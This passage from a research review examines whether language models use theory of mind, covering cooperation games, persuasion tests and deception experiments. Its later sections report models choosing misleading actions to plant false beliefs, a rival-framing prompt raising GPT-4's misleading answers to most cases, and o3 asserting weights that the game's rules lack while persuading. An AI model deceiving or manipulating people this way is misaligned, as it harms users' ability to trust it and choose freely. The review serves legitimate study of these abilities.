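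This result is evidence against the simple account in which a model predicts its partner's move and then picks the best reply, because a player doing that could not reliably do so much better than its predictions allow. The model may have repeated whichever move had been winning, which requires no prediction. It may also have made better predictions while playing than when researchers asked for them. In either case, its answer about the partner doesn't show what it relied on when choosing a move. Good play is therefore weak evidence that a model has used a belief, just as a correct answer about a belief is weak evidence that the model will play well.

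Riemer and colleagues describe this pattern as unique to the trained model, but their results for Llama 3 show it too. With a step-by-step prompt, Llama 3 correctly predicted an unchanging partner's move in rock-paper-scissors only 39.3% of the time. Following those predictions would have given a regret of 0.91, but its actual regret was 0.21.

The model with reasoning training played excellently against unchanging partners, but the study doesn't isolate the training's effect. The researchers didn't test the same model without the training, and this model saw the games' real action names while Llama 3 saw arbitrary letters. In rock-paper-scissors against a reactive partner, where the model had to consider how its move would affect the partner's next one, it barely beat random play. The reported regret of 4.79 for the prisoner's dilemma against a partner who copies the model's last move is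 probably an error, because the game's payoffs don't allow a regret much above 3.

### Working with partners who lack information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, posted in May 2026) is a more realistic test. Two to four agents, each controlled by a language model, work together in a simulated house on tasks such as putting a picture frame on the right cabinet and opening the fridge. Each agent has private information, can't enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. To succeed, the agents have to work out who needs which fact and get it to them in time.

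A task counts as complete if all the objects are in the right state at the end. The researchers then ask each agent about another agent's knowledge, such as what agent 2 would report about whether cabinet 31 is open. These belief probes measure literal theory of mind, and task completion is meant to measure functional theory of mind. The table gives the average percentage of successful attempts on the standard and hard sets of tasks.

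| Model | Standard, tasks | Standard, probes | Hard, tasks | Hard, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

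On the hard set, the seven models averaged 45.0% on the probes, but none completed any task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues emphasize this contrast, which compares an average with a much stricter measure. The gap is still large when the probes and tasks are scored the same way. Average task completion was 5.2%, and when success in all three attempts was required, the models averaged 16.4% on the probes and zero on the tasks.

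But on the standard set, there was almost no gap on average. Both Gemini models did better on the tasks than on the probes, and only o3 and GPT-5.4 mini did clearly worse. The gap on the hard set may come partly from how the researchers chose the tasks. They wanted tasks that a model failed with partial information but could complete with full information, and they used earlier failures as examples when generating new ones. This lowers task scores, but they didn't select for failure on the probes. The scores also appear to come from only 40 tasks in each set.

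### Failures of planning and communication

An agent can fail these tasks for reasons unrelated to beliefs, such as being unable to find or move an object. To control for this, Juneja and colleagues ran each proposed task with all private information shared among the agents and rejected the task if they still failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks would have been impossible even with full information. In the main test, the agents also had twice as many turns and messages as in the full-information run.

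This control largely rules out problems with moving around the house and handling objects as the cause of the drop between the two conditions. But revealing everything also removes the need to communicate and to plan with incomplete information. The drop therefore reflects both failures to use beliefs and failures to send messages in time, divide up work or keep track of constraints.

The researchers read 40 failed attempts and classed 37 as failures to coordinate what the agents knew. In one, an agent knew that the picture frame belonged on cabinet 43 but could not enter the kitchen, where the cabinet was. It spent 15 turns on other jobs before sending the number. By then, a partner had guessed cabinet 40 and had another agent put the frame there. The first agent may not have realized that its partners lacked the number, or it may have known this and planned its time badly. The probes can't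 show which explanation is right, because the researchers asked them only after the attempt ended.

Other cases in the audit look more like poor communication. One agent could message only one partner but tried to contact another. After the system told it whom it could reach, it sent that partner a less important fact and later tried the blocked one again. Another agent opened the fridge but never told anyone. Its silence may show that it didn't consider what its partners knew, but can't by itself explain a failed task, since completion depends only on the state of the objects.

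Juneja and colleagues didn't test step-by-step prompting or belief reminders, so their study doesn't show whether either would narrow the gap. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which allowing the private notes to include advice on how to coordinate, such as whom to ask and whom to tell, raised average task completion from 26.7% to 43.5%. The agents could carry out a plan for sharing information better than they could devise one. Such advice supplies both the reasoning about other agents' knowledge and the plan, so this experiment can't separate their effects either.

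### Forecasting a conversation from stated beliefs

Another way to isolate the use of beliefs is to state them and ask only what follows. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, posted April 2026) does this with real conversations from counseling, emotional support and charity fundraising. In the inference task, a model reads part of a conversation and identifies a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the forecasting task, it sees a description of all six states, without the conversation, and chooses the most likely continuation from four options.

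| Model | Inferring states | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.5 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9 | 9.9 |

These are averages over the three kinds of conversation. Guessing would score 25%, but 12 of the 14 models scored lower than that on forecasting. Yadav and colleagues call forecasting functional theory of mind, but it is literal theory of mind under Riemer and colleagues' definition, because the model predicts what other people will say and doesn't choose an action. Forecasting is closer to a behavior question with no story and a very full belief reminder, and even with that reminder most models did worse than guessing.

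The models may have chosen wrong options because GPT-4o wrote them to resemble the right one, which was what the people had actually said next. People don't always say what best fits a summary of their state of mind, so an invented continuation may sometimes look like the better match. Professional checkers often disagreed about the forecasting questions, and the researchers kept only 54% of the questions. In a sample of 20, a counselor answered every question correctly, while one of the researchers and Gemini 3 Pro each answered 80% correctly. Experts can therefore solve at least some of the questions, but 20 is a small sample for validating the whole test.

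The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are both reasoning-trained, but their forecasting scores were almost 68 points apart. When Yadav and colleagues gave Mistral 24B the written reasoning from Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral's score on the counseling questions rose from 5.9% to 60.0%, but with GPT-5's reasoning it rose only to 7.0%. The researchers had removed direct references to the option letters, but Gemini's reasoning still discussed and rejected the options one by one. Mistral may have worked out which option Gemini chose without learning to use the stated beliefs.

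Restoring the conversation helped some models much more than others. On a sample of 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 27.9% with the states alone to 42.9% with a summary and 65.0% with the full conversation. GPT-5 reached only 22.5% with the full conversation and Mistral 24B reached 15.8%, so missing context can't be the main reason for their low scores.

### Helping a user who is mistaken

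An assistant often has to act on a request that rests on a false belief. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who gets an error because Python can't find a package, concludes that the package isn't installed, and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is installed, but in a different Python environment from the one the program is using. Reinstalling it would do what the user asked without fixing the error.

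The problem appears to be common. The researchers examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents and judged about 47% of the instructions incomplete or incorrect. The agents noticed the flaw and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases.

The test was first posted in February 2026 and has since been updated with newer models. It has 390 cases about software, education, culture and personal preferences. Ruan and colleagues compared two main conditions. In the separate condition, they asked the model about the user's beliefs, background and the solution in three unconnected runs. In the guided condition, they told the model to infer the beliefs and background first and then use them in its solution. They also tried a generic step-by-step prompt. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored the solutions against a checklist for each case, and its scores agreed well with those of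 human experts on a sample of 300.

| Model | Separate runs | Generic step-by-step prompt | Beliefs first, then solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 26.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 20.7 | 31.2 |

The scores are averages over the four subjects, with no earlier conversation between the user and the assistant. Generic reasoning raised them by only 1.6 and 1.1 points, but they rose by 13.0 and 11.6 when the model first inferred the user's beliefs. Across three models and four subjects, the guided prompt beat generic reasoning in most comparisons. It also beat the separate runs in 22 of 24 comparisons across six models, although one small model gained only 1.9 points on average.

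These gains resemble those from the awareness prompt in the two-sentence stories, but part of them may come from better inference rather than better use of the same inference. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score for identifying the user's belief rose from 45.6 in the separate runs to 54.6 with the guided prompt. We also can't calculate an inference-use gap by subtracting the solution score from the belief score, because the two scores use different checklists.

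Like the two-sentence stories, the test has no matching cases in which the person is right, so the guided prompt may help simply by making models treat every request as suspect.

### Why mismatched beliefs are a useful control

Ruan and colleagues then gave the models the user's true belief, true background or both in some runs, and the belief and background of a user from a different case in others. True information generally improved the solutions, while mismatched information lowered the average score of every model tested.

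The mismatched condition helps separate the effect of a belief's content from the effect of a cue to consider beliefs. A prompt with someone else's beliefs still gives that cue, and it is about as long as a prompt with the right ones. If the cue or the extra text had produced the whole gain, mismatched beliefs should have helped too. They made the solutions worse, so the models must have been using the information about the user in the prompt.

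The two-sentence stories couldn't show this as clearly because the correct reminder is the same in all of them. Here each user has a different belief, so swapping beliefs between cases changes the information the model receives.

The control still doesn't prove that the models reasoned from the belief to a suitable action. A note about a cook's ideas on sesame paste might lower a model's score just by distracting it from a software problem. The user's actual belief can also give away the solution. If the prompt says the user believes a package is missing, that may hint that the package is there. A stricter control would use a different but plausible belief about the same problem and test whether the advice changed in the right way.

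Ruan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for identifying the user's belief and background and for solving the problem. Its average solution score rose from 31.6 to 41.1 with ten turns of earlier conversation, but only from 11.1 to 15.1 without any. Both gains are measured against the untrained model, so they don't show how much the rewards for identifying beliefs and background helped beyond the reward for good solutions.

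Finally, they tried a prompt that tells agents to consider one another's mental states. They used it on HiddenBench and AgentWebBench, two tests of cooperation in which each agent has only part of the information.

| Model and test | Ordinary prompt | Prompt about mental states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, HiddenBench | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, HiddenBench | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentWebBench | 29.6 | 34.9 |
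| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AgentWebBench | 41.6 | 45.9 |

These scores measure how well the group did its task, so the agents earned no credit just for describing one another's beliefs. The gains of 4 to 8 points suggest that a reminder to consider other agents can improve what models do as well as what they predict. But these comparisons don't include a generic reasoning prompt, which might have produced some of the improvement.

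## Changing what others believe

A coding assistant can notice a user's mistaken belief and fix the problem without changing the user's mind. A salesperson or a poker player has to choose what to say or show so that another person comes to believe something and acts on it. Psychologists call this ability planning theory of mind. Functional theory of mind only requires adapting one's own actions to another agent, whereas planning theory of mind also requires predicting how each possible message would change the other person's beliefs and what that person would then do.

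### Choosing which facts to disclose

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested this with a game called MindGames. A persuader sends up to eight messages to a target, which has to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them. Two of those four would make the target prefer the persuader's favorite proposal, and the other two would make it prefer a different one. The persuader therefore can't win by disclosing everything or by talking only about its favorite, and the rules forbid false facts.

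The target is a simple program. Given the information it has, it chooses the proposal that best fits its preferences. It discloses that information and those preferences only in response to questions, and rhetoric does not affect its choice.

In one round, the proposals are AI policies that affect safety, development speed and public trust. The persuader wants policy A. The target dislikes fast development, likes public trust and starts out preferring C. It doesn't know that A slows development, that C speeds it up, or that B both slows development and raises trust. Suppose that each effect the target likes adds a point and each effect it dislikes subtracts one. The rules of the game then fix how the three policies compare, with A's starting score set to zero:

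| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development and C speeds it up | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In the second row, A and C are tied, and the target keeps its earlier preference in a tie. The persuader wins by disclosing the two facts in the third row and saying nothing about B.

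The game has two conditions. In the revealed condition, the persuader sees what the target knows and likes, so a single well-chosen message can win. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to do four things:

1. Ask what the target knows about the proposals.
2. Ask what it likes and dislikes.
3. Work out which missing facts would lead it to the right choice.
4. Disclose those facts and no others.

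The order matters because the persuader can't take back a fact once it has disclosed it.

Guessing rarely works. If a persuader makes n disclosures at random from the nine facts, possibly repeating some, its chance of revealing both helpful facts and neither harmful one is:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts, and the second is the chance that both helpful facts come up among the remaining seven. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six disclosures. Moore and colleagues used a more generous baseline of 10%.

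### Finding out what the target thinks

Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people, who played about 200 games in each condition. They won 29% of the hidden games and 22% of the revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning-trained model, won 78% of the revealed games but did not score significantly above the 10% baseline in the hidden ones. DeepSeek-R1 won about 70% of the revealed games. GPT-4o and two Llama models, which have no reasoning training, won 20% or less even though the prompt let them reason before each message. All the models did about equally badly in the hidden games.

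The reasoning-trained models made good use of a target's beliefs and preferences when the prompt listed them, but did not find them out for themselves. This is almost the reverse of the failure in the two-sentence stories, where models worked out what Mary knew and then failed to use it. Reasoning training seems to help much more with the calculation in the table above, which is close to a logic puzzle, than with realizing that some of the numbers are missing.

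People asked about everything the target knew and liked in about 40% of games, while the models did so in 0% to 23%. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose over the eight messages, from zero after the first to 29% after the last, while the models did no better with eight messages than with one.

Moore and colleagues then tried to get the models to ask more questions in the hidden condition. A hint that the persuader might want to ask about preferences made o1-preview ask more often but did not clearly help it win. Showing it one successful game raised its success rate from about 20% to 60%. Making it choose on each turn between disclosing a fact and asking a question raised the rate to 80%, about as high as in the revealed condition. Each variant had only 20 games, so the true success rate for the variant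 that scored 60% could be from about 39% to 78%.

The forced-choice result is hard to reconcile with Moore and colleagues' conclusion that language models lack planning theory of mind. The menu contained no information about the particular target, yet o1-preview apparently found out what it needed and used it. This supports the argument for latent capacity, at least for this model. DeepSeek-R1 also improved with the menu, but not with the solved game. The models without reasoning training asked far more questions in some variants, in one case in every game, but still did not win more often, so they evidently could not use the answers.

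The human scores also call for caution. Some people won all their games and others won none, which suggests that many did not understand the instructions. Seeing the target's beliefs and preferences didn't help them, and they often asked for information already on their screens. The 29% shows that some people can do the whole task, but not that people in general are good at it.

### Persuading people instead of a program

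OpenAI's o3, a newer model, did no better against the same program. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with o3. The first repeated the original game and compared o3 with the same 124 people. In the second, human targets played a role with assigned preferences and could earn a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those preferences. In the third, human targets acted on their own views, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table gives the percentage of games in which the target chose the persuader's favorite proposal.

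| Target | People, hidden | People, revealed | o3, hidden | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29 | 22 | 6 | 65 |
| People with assigned preferences | 34 | 35 | 51 | 66 |
| People with their own views | 37 | 54 | 43 | 94 |

Against the program, o3's hidden score was no better than chance. It averaged 4.7 questions per game but also 5.3 disclosures, while human players averaged 6.1 questions and 2.5 disclosures. Five disclosures picked at random would win 7.4% of games, slightly more than o3 won.

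In one transcript, o3 was trying to get the target to choose policy A, and first told it that A would speed up AI development and increase public trust. It asked about the target's preferences only later, and the target turned out to dislike both effects. o3 then pointed out that A would also reduce safety, which counted in A's favor because the target disliked safety too, and claimed that this effect was more than three times as large as the others. The game's rules include no such weights, and under them A still scored lower than B. o3 could not withdraw its opening message.

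o3's difficulty largely disappeared with human targets. It won 51% of the hidden games against people with assigned preferences, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game. In both experiments with human targets, o3 scored higher than the human persuaders in every condition, but the difference was statistically significant only in the revealed games.

People are easier to persuade than the program for several reasons. They reveal what they care about without being asked, for instance by asking which proposal is best for the environment. They can also settle a tie in the persuader's favor, which the program never does. To measure the effect of such differences, the researchers calculated what the program would have chosen given the facts disclosed in each conversation. In the hidden games with assigned preferences, those facts would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time, whether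 the persuader was o3 or a human.

The targets made the same choice as the program in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20%, and one that was better for them in the other 19%, so they were not simply making mistakes. Some games had a proposal that suited both sides better than the target's first choice, and people found it more readily than the program did.

When people acted on their own views, a persuader could also try to change what they cared about. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, an attempt to change how much someone values safety rather than to supply a missing fact.

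The samples in these two experiments are small because the researchers discarded any game in which the target's first choice did not match the assigned or estimated preferences. They kept 184 of 413 games in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third. o3's 94% comes from 18 games. In the third experiment, they excluded 72% to 78% of o3's games but 45% to 52% of the human persuaders' games. Targets made their first choice before the conversation began, so the persuaders could not have caused this difference, but the targets o3 faced may have differed from those the human persuaders faced.

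### Influence without a model of beliefs

Moore and colleagues conclude that planning theory of mind and persuasion are separate abilities. They suggest that o3 relies on learned associations between certain kinds of message and success, while people can also reason about beliefs and desires as causes of behavior. They acknowledge that o3 could have failed against the program for other reasons, such as weak planning over several turns or a poor fit with such an uncooperative partner. The o1-preview result with the menu makes those explanations more plausible.

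The evidence that the two abilities are separate is stronger than the evidence for the account of what o3 does internally. Changing someone's mind doesn't show that a model worked out what the person believed. It may have offered a familiar argument, or so many facts that some were bound to appeal. This applies to the human persuaders too, since they asked far fewer questions when their targets were people.

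It also follows that a model can fail every test of planning theory of mind and still be very persuasive. Judging o3's influence on people by its 6% would have badly underestimated that influence. Still, o3 probably does sometimes use information about a target, since its 65% against the program in the revealed condition would be hard to reach without taking the listed preferences into account.

Larger experiments on real persuasion also suggest that the amount of information matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI changed people's views on policy more than elite debaters did and was over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. But its advantage over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write messages of human length at human speed.

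Tailoring messages to individuals should make AI much more persuasive if its persuasiveness comes mainly from modeling the listener. The evidence that it does is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalization had only small effects.

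### Choosing an action that creates a false belief

Deception should be better evidence of theory of mind than open-ended persuasion because, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the deceiver has to treat another person's false belief as a step in its own plan. In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff (2023) tested whether models could choose to create such a false belief, and whether reasoning helped.

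In the simple version, a burglar asks the model which of two rooms contains an expensive item. The prompt gives the model the goal of preventing the theft, so the model should point to the room without the item. A second version replaces the spoken answer with a label that the model can stick on one of two boxes.

In the nested version, somebody has warned the burglar to expect a trick. The burglar will do the opposite of what the model recommends, so the model should point to the room that contains the item. Hagendorff also asked closely matching belief questions, in which the recommendation or label was already in place and the model had to say where the other person would look. The table gives the percentage of belief questions answered correctly, then the percentage of times the model chose the action that would mislead the burglar.

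| Model and task | Where will they look? | Misleading action | With step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, simple, room | 98.8 | 89.6 | not reported |
| ChatGPT, simple, label | 83.3 | 97.9 | not reported |
| GPT-4, simple, room | 99.2 | 98.3 | not reported |
| GPT-4, simple, label | 97.5 | 100.0 | not reported |
| ChatGPT, nested, room | 85.8 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| ChatGPT, nested, label | 93.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
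| GPT-4, nested, room | 95.4 | 11.7 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4, nested, label | 98.8 | 62.1 | 72.9 |

These results are from July 2023. The journal version of *Deception abilities emerged in large language models*, published in 2024, reports GPT-4's average across the two tasks as 99.16% for the simple cases and, with step-by-step prompting, 71.46% for the nested ones.

On the nested tasks, GPT-4 knew where a forewarned person would look but usually failed to use this when choosing a room. The step-by-step prompt closed about 70% of that gap:

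(70.0 − 11.7) / (95.4 − 11.7) = 58.3 / 83.7 = 70%

The prompt closed about 30% of the gap for the labels. It didn't help ChatGPT, whose scores near 5% suggest that it treated the nested cases as simple ones despite the warning. The prompt told the model to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge, so it is closer to the awareness prompt for the two-sentence stories than to a generic prompt.

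In the nested cases, the misleading action was to point to the right room, so a reluctance to lie can't explain the low scores. But this also makes GPT-4's gain harder to interpret, because a prompt that merely made it more truthful would raise its nested scores without improving its reasoning about the burglar. Testing the simple cases with the same prompt would distinguish better reasoning from greater truthfulness, since a more truthful model would do worse on them.

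### Arranging what others see

Newer models can do much more than choose between two rooms. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) gave models a list of beliefs to create in simulated characters without talking to them. The models could only move characters and objects between rooms, put objects in containers and change their settings. The characters believed what they had seen and knew nothing about what happened in their absence.

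One goal is that Olivia should be in the cafeteria and believe that the laptop is in the break room, when it is really in the reception. This takes three steps:

1. Bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to the reception while she is away.

The task reverses the Sally-Anne story by having the model arrange the events that give Sally her false belief. Harder tasks combine up to three goals or involve beliefs about other people's beliefs. For each task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which the goal had already come about, and asked the model what each character believed and where everything was. The table gives the percentage of the 440 false-belief tasks that each model got entirely right.

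| Player | Answering questions | Creating the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| People | not tested | 54.8 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions about beliefs, but it scored 50 points lower when it had to create beliefs. GPT-5 had no such gap. Both models were trained to reason and could use up to 4,096 reasoning tokens per step, so the opportunity to reason doesn't explain the difference. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have made GPT-5 better at tasks in this format.

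GPT-5's success at one version of a task was also a weak predictor of its success at the other. It created the right beliefs in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and in 73% of those whose questions it had got wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 52% and 31%. This resembles the mismatch between predictions and moves in the rock-paper-scissors games.

Another 160 tasks required only true beliefs, so a model could not do well by hiding everything from everyone. The two-sentence stories have no such check. All the models and the human players did better on the true-belief tasks than on the false-belief tasks.

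The comparison with people is less exact, because the people used a drag-and-drop display while the models worked in text, and the researchers included only people who had passed two practice tasks. The simulated characters were also far easier to mislead than real people, since they went wherever the model sent them without questioning it.

### Being able to mislead and tending to

GPT-5's 79.5% and GPT-4's near-perfect scores on the simple burglar tasks measure ability. In both tests, the prompt supplied an aim that the model could achieve only by giving someone a false belief. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises this objection to Hagendorff's study and adds that the prompt also states who knows what. A high score therefore shows that a model can work out how to achieve a given aim in a given situation, but not that it would adopt such an aim by itself.

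In one test closer to that question, Hagendorff replaced the burglar with somebody who just wants to look at the expensive item, which removed the model's reason for hiding it. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room in 0.4% of these cases, compared with 98.3% when it had a theft to prevent. It put the label on the wrong box in 22.9% of cases, and ChatGPT did so in 35.8%.

Hagendorff reads these cases as slight misalignment. They could also be ordinary errors, or the models may have assumed that a person alone with a valuable object and a misleading label would want to protect it. Hagendorff then added an opening text that described other people as rivals and invited unethical strategies. GPT-4's rates of misleading answers rose to 59.6% for the rooms and 90.8% for the labels. Its ability had presumably not changed, so the text before the question can shift how often the same model misleads from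 almost never to most of the time.

Hagendorff says his study can't show how inclined models are to deceive in general, and Slater and colleagues say the same about theirs. The characters' beliefs in these studies served no purpose beyond the task, so the results don't show when a model would choose to create a false belief for reasons of its own.
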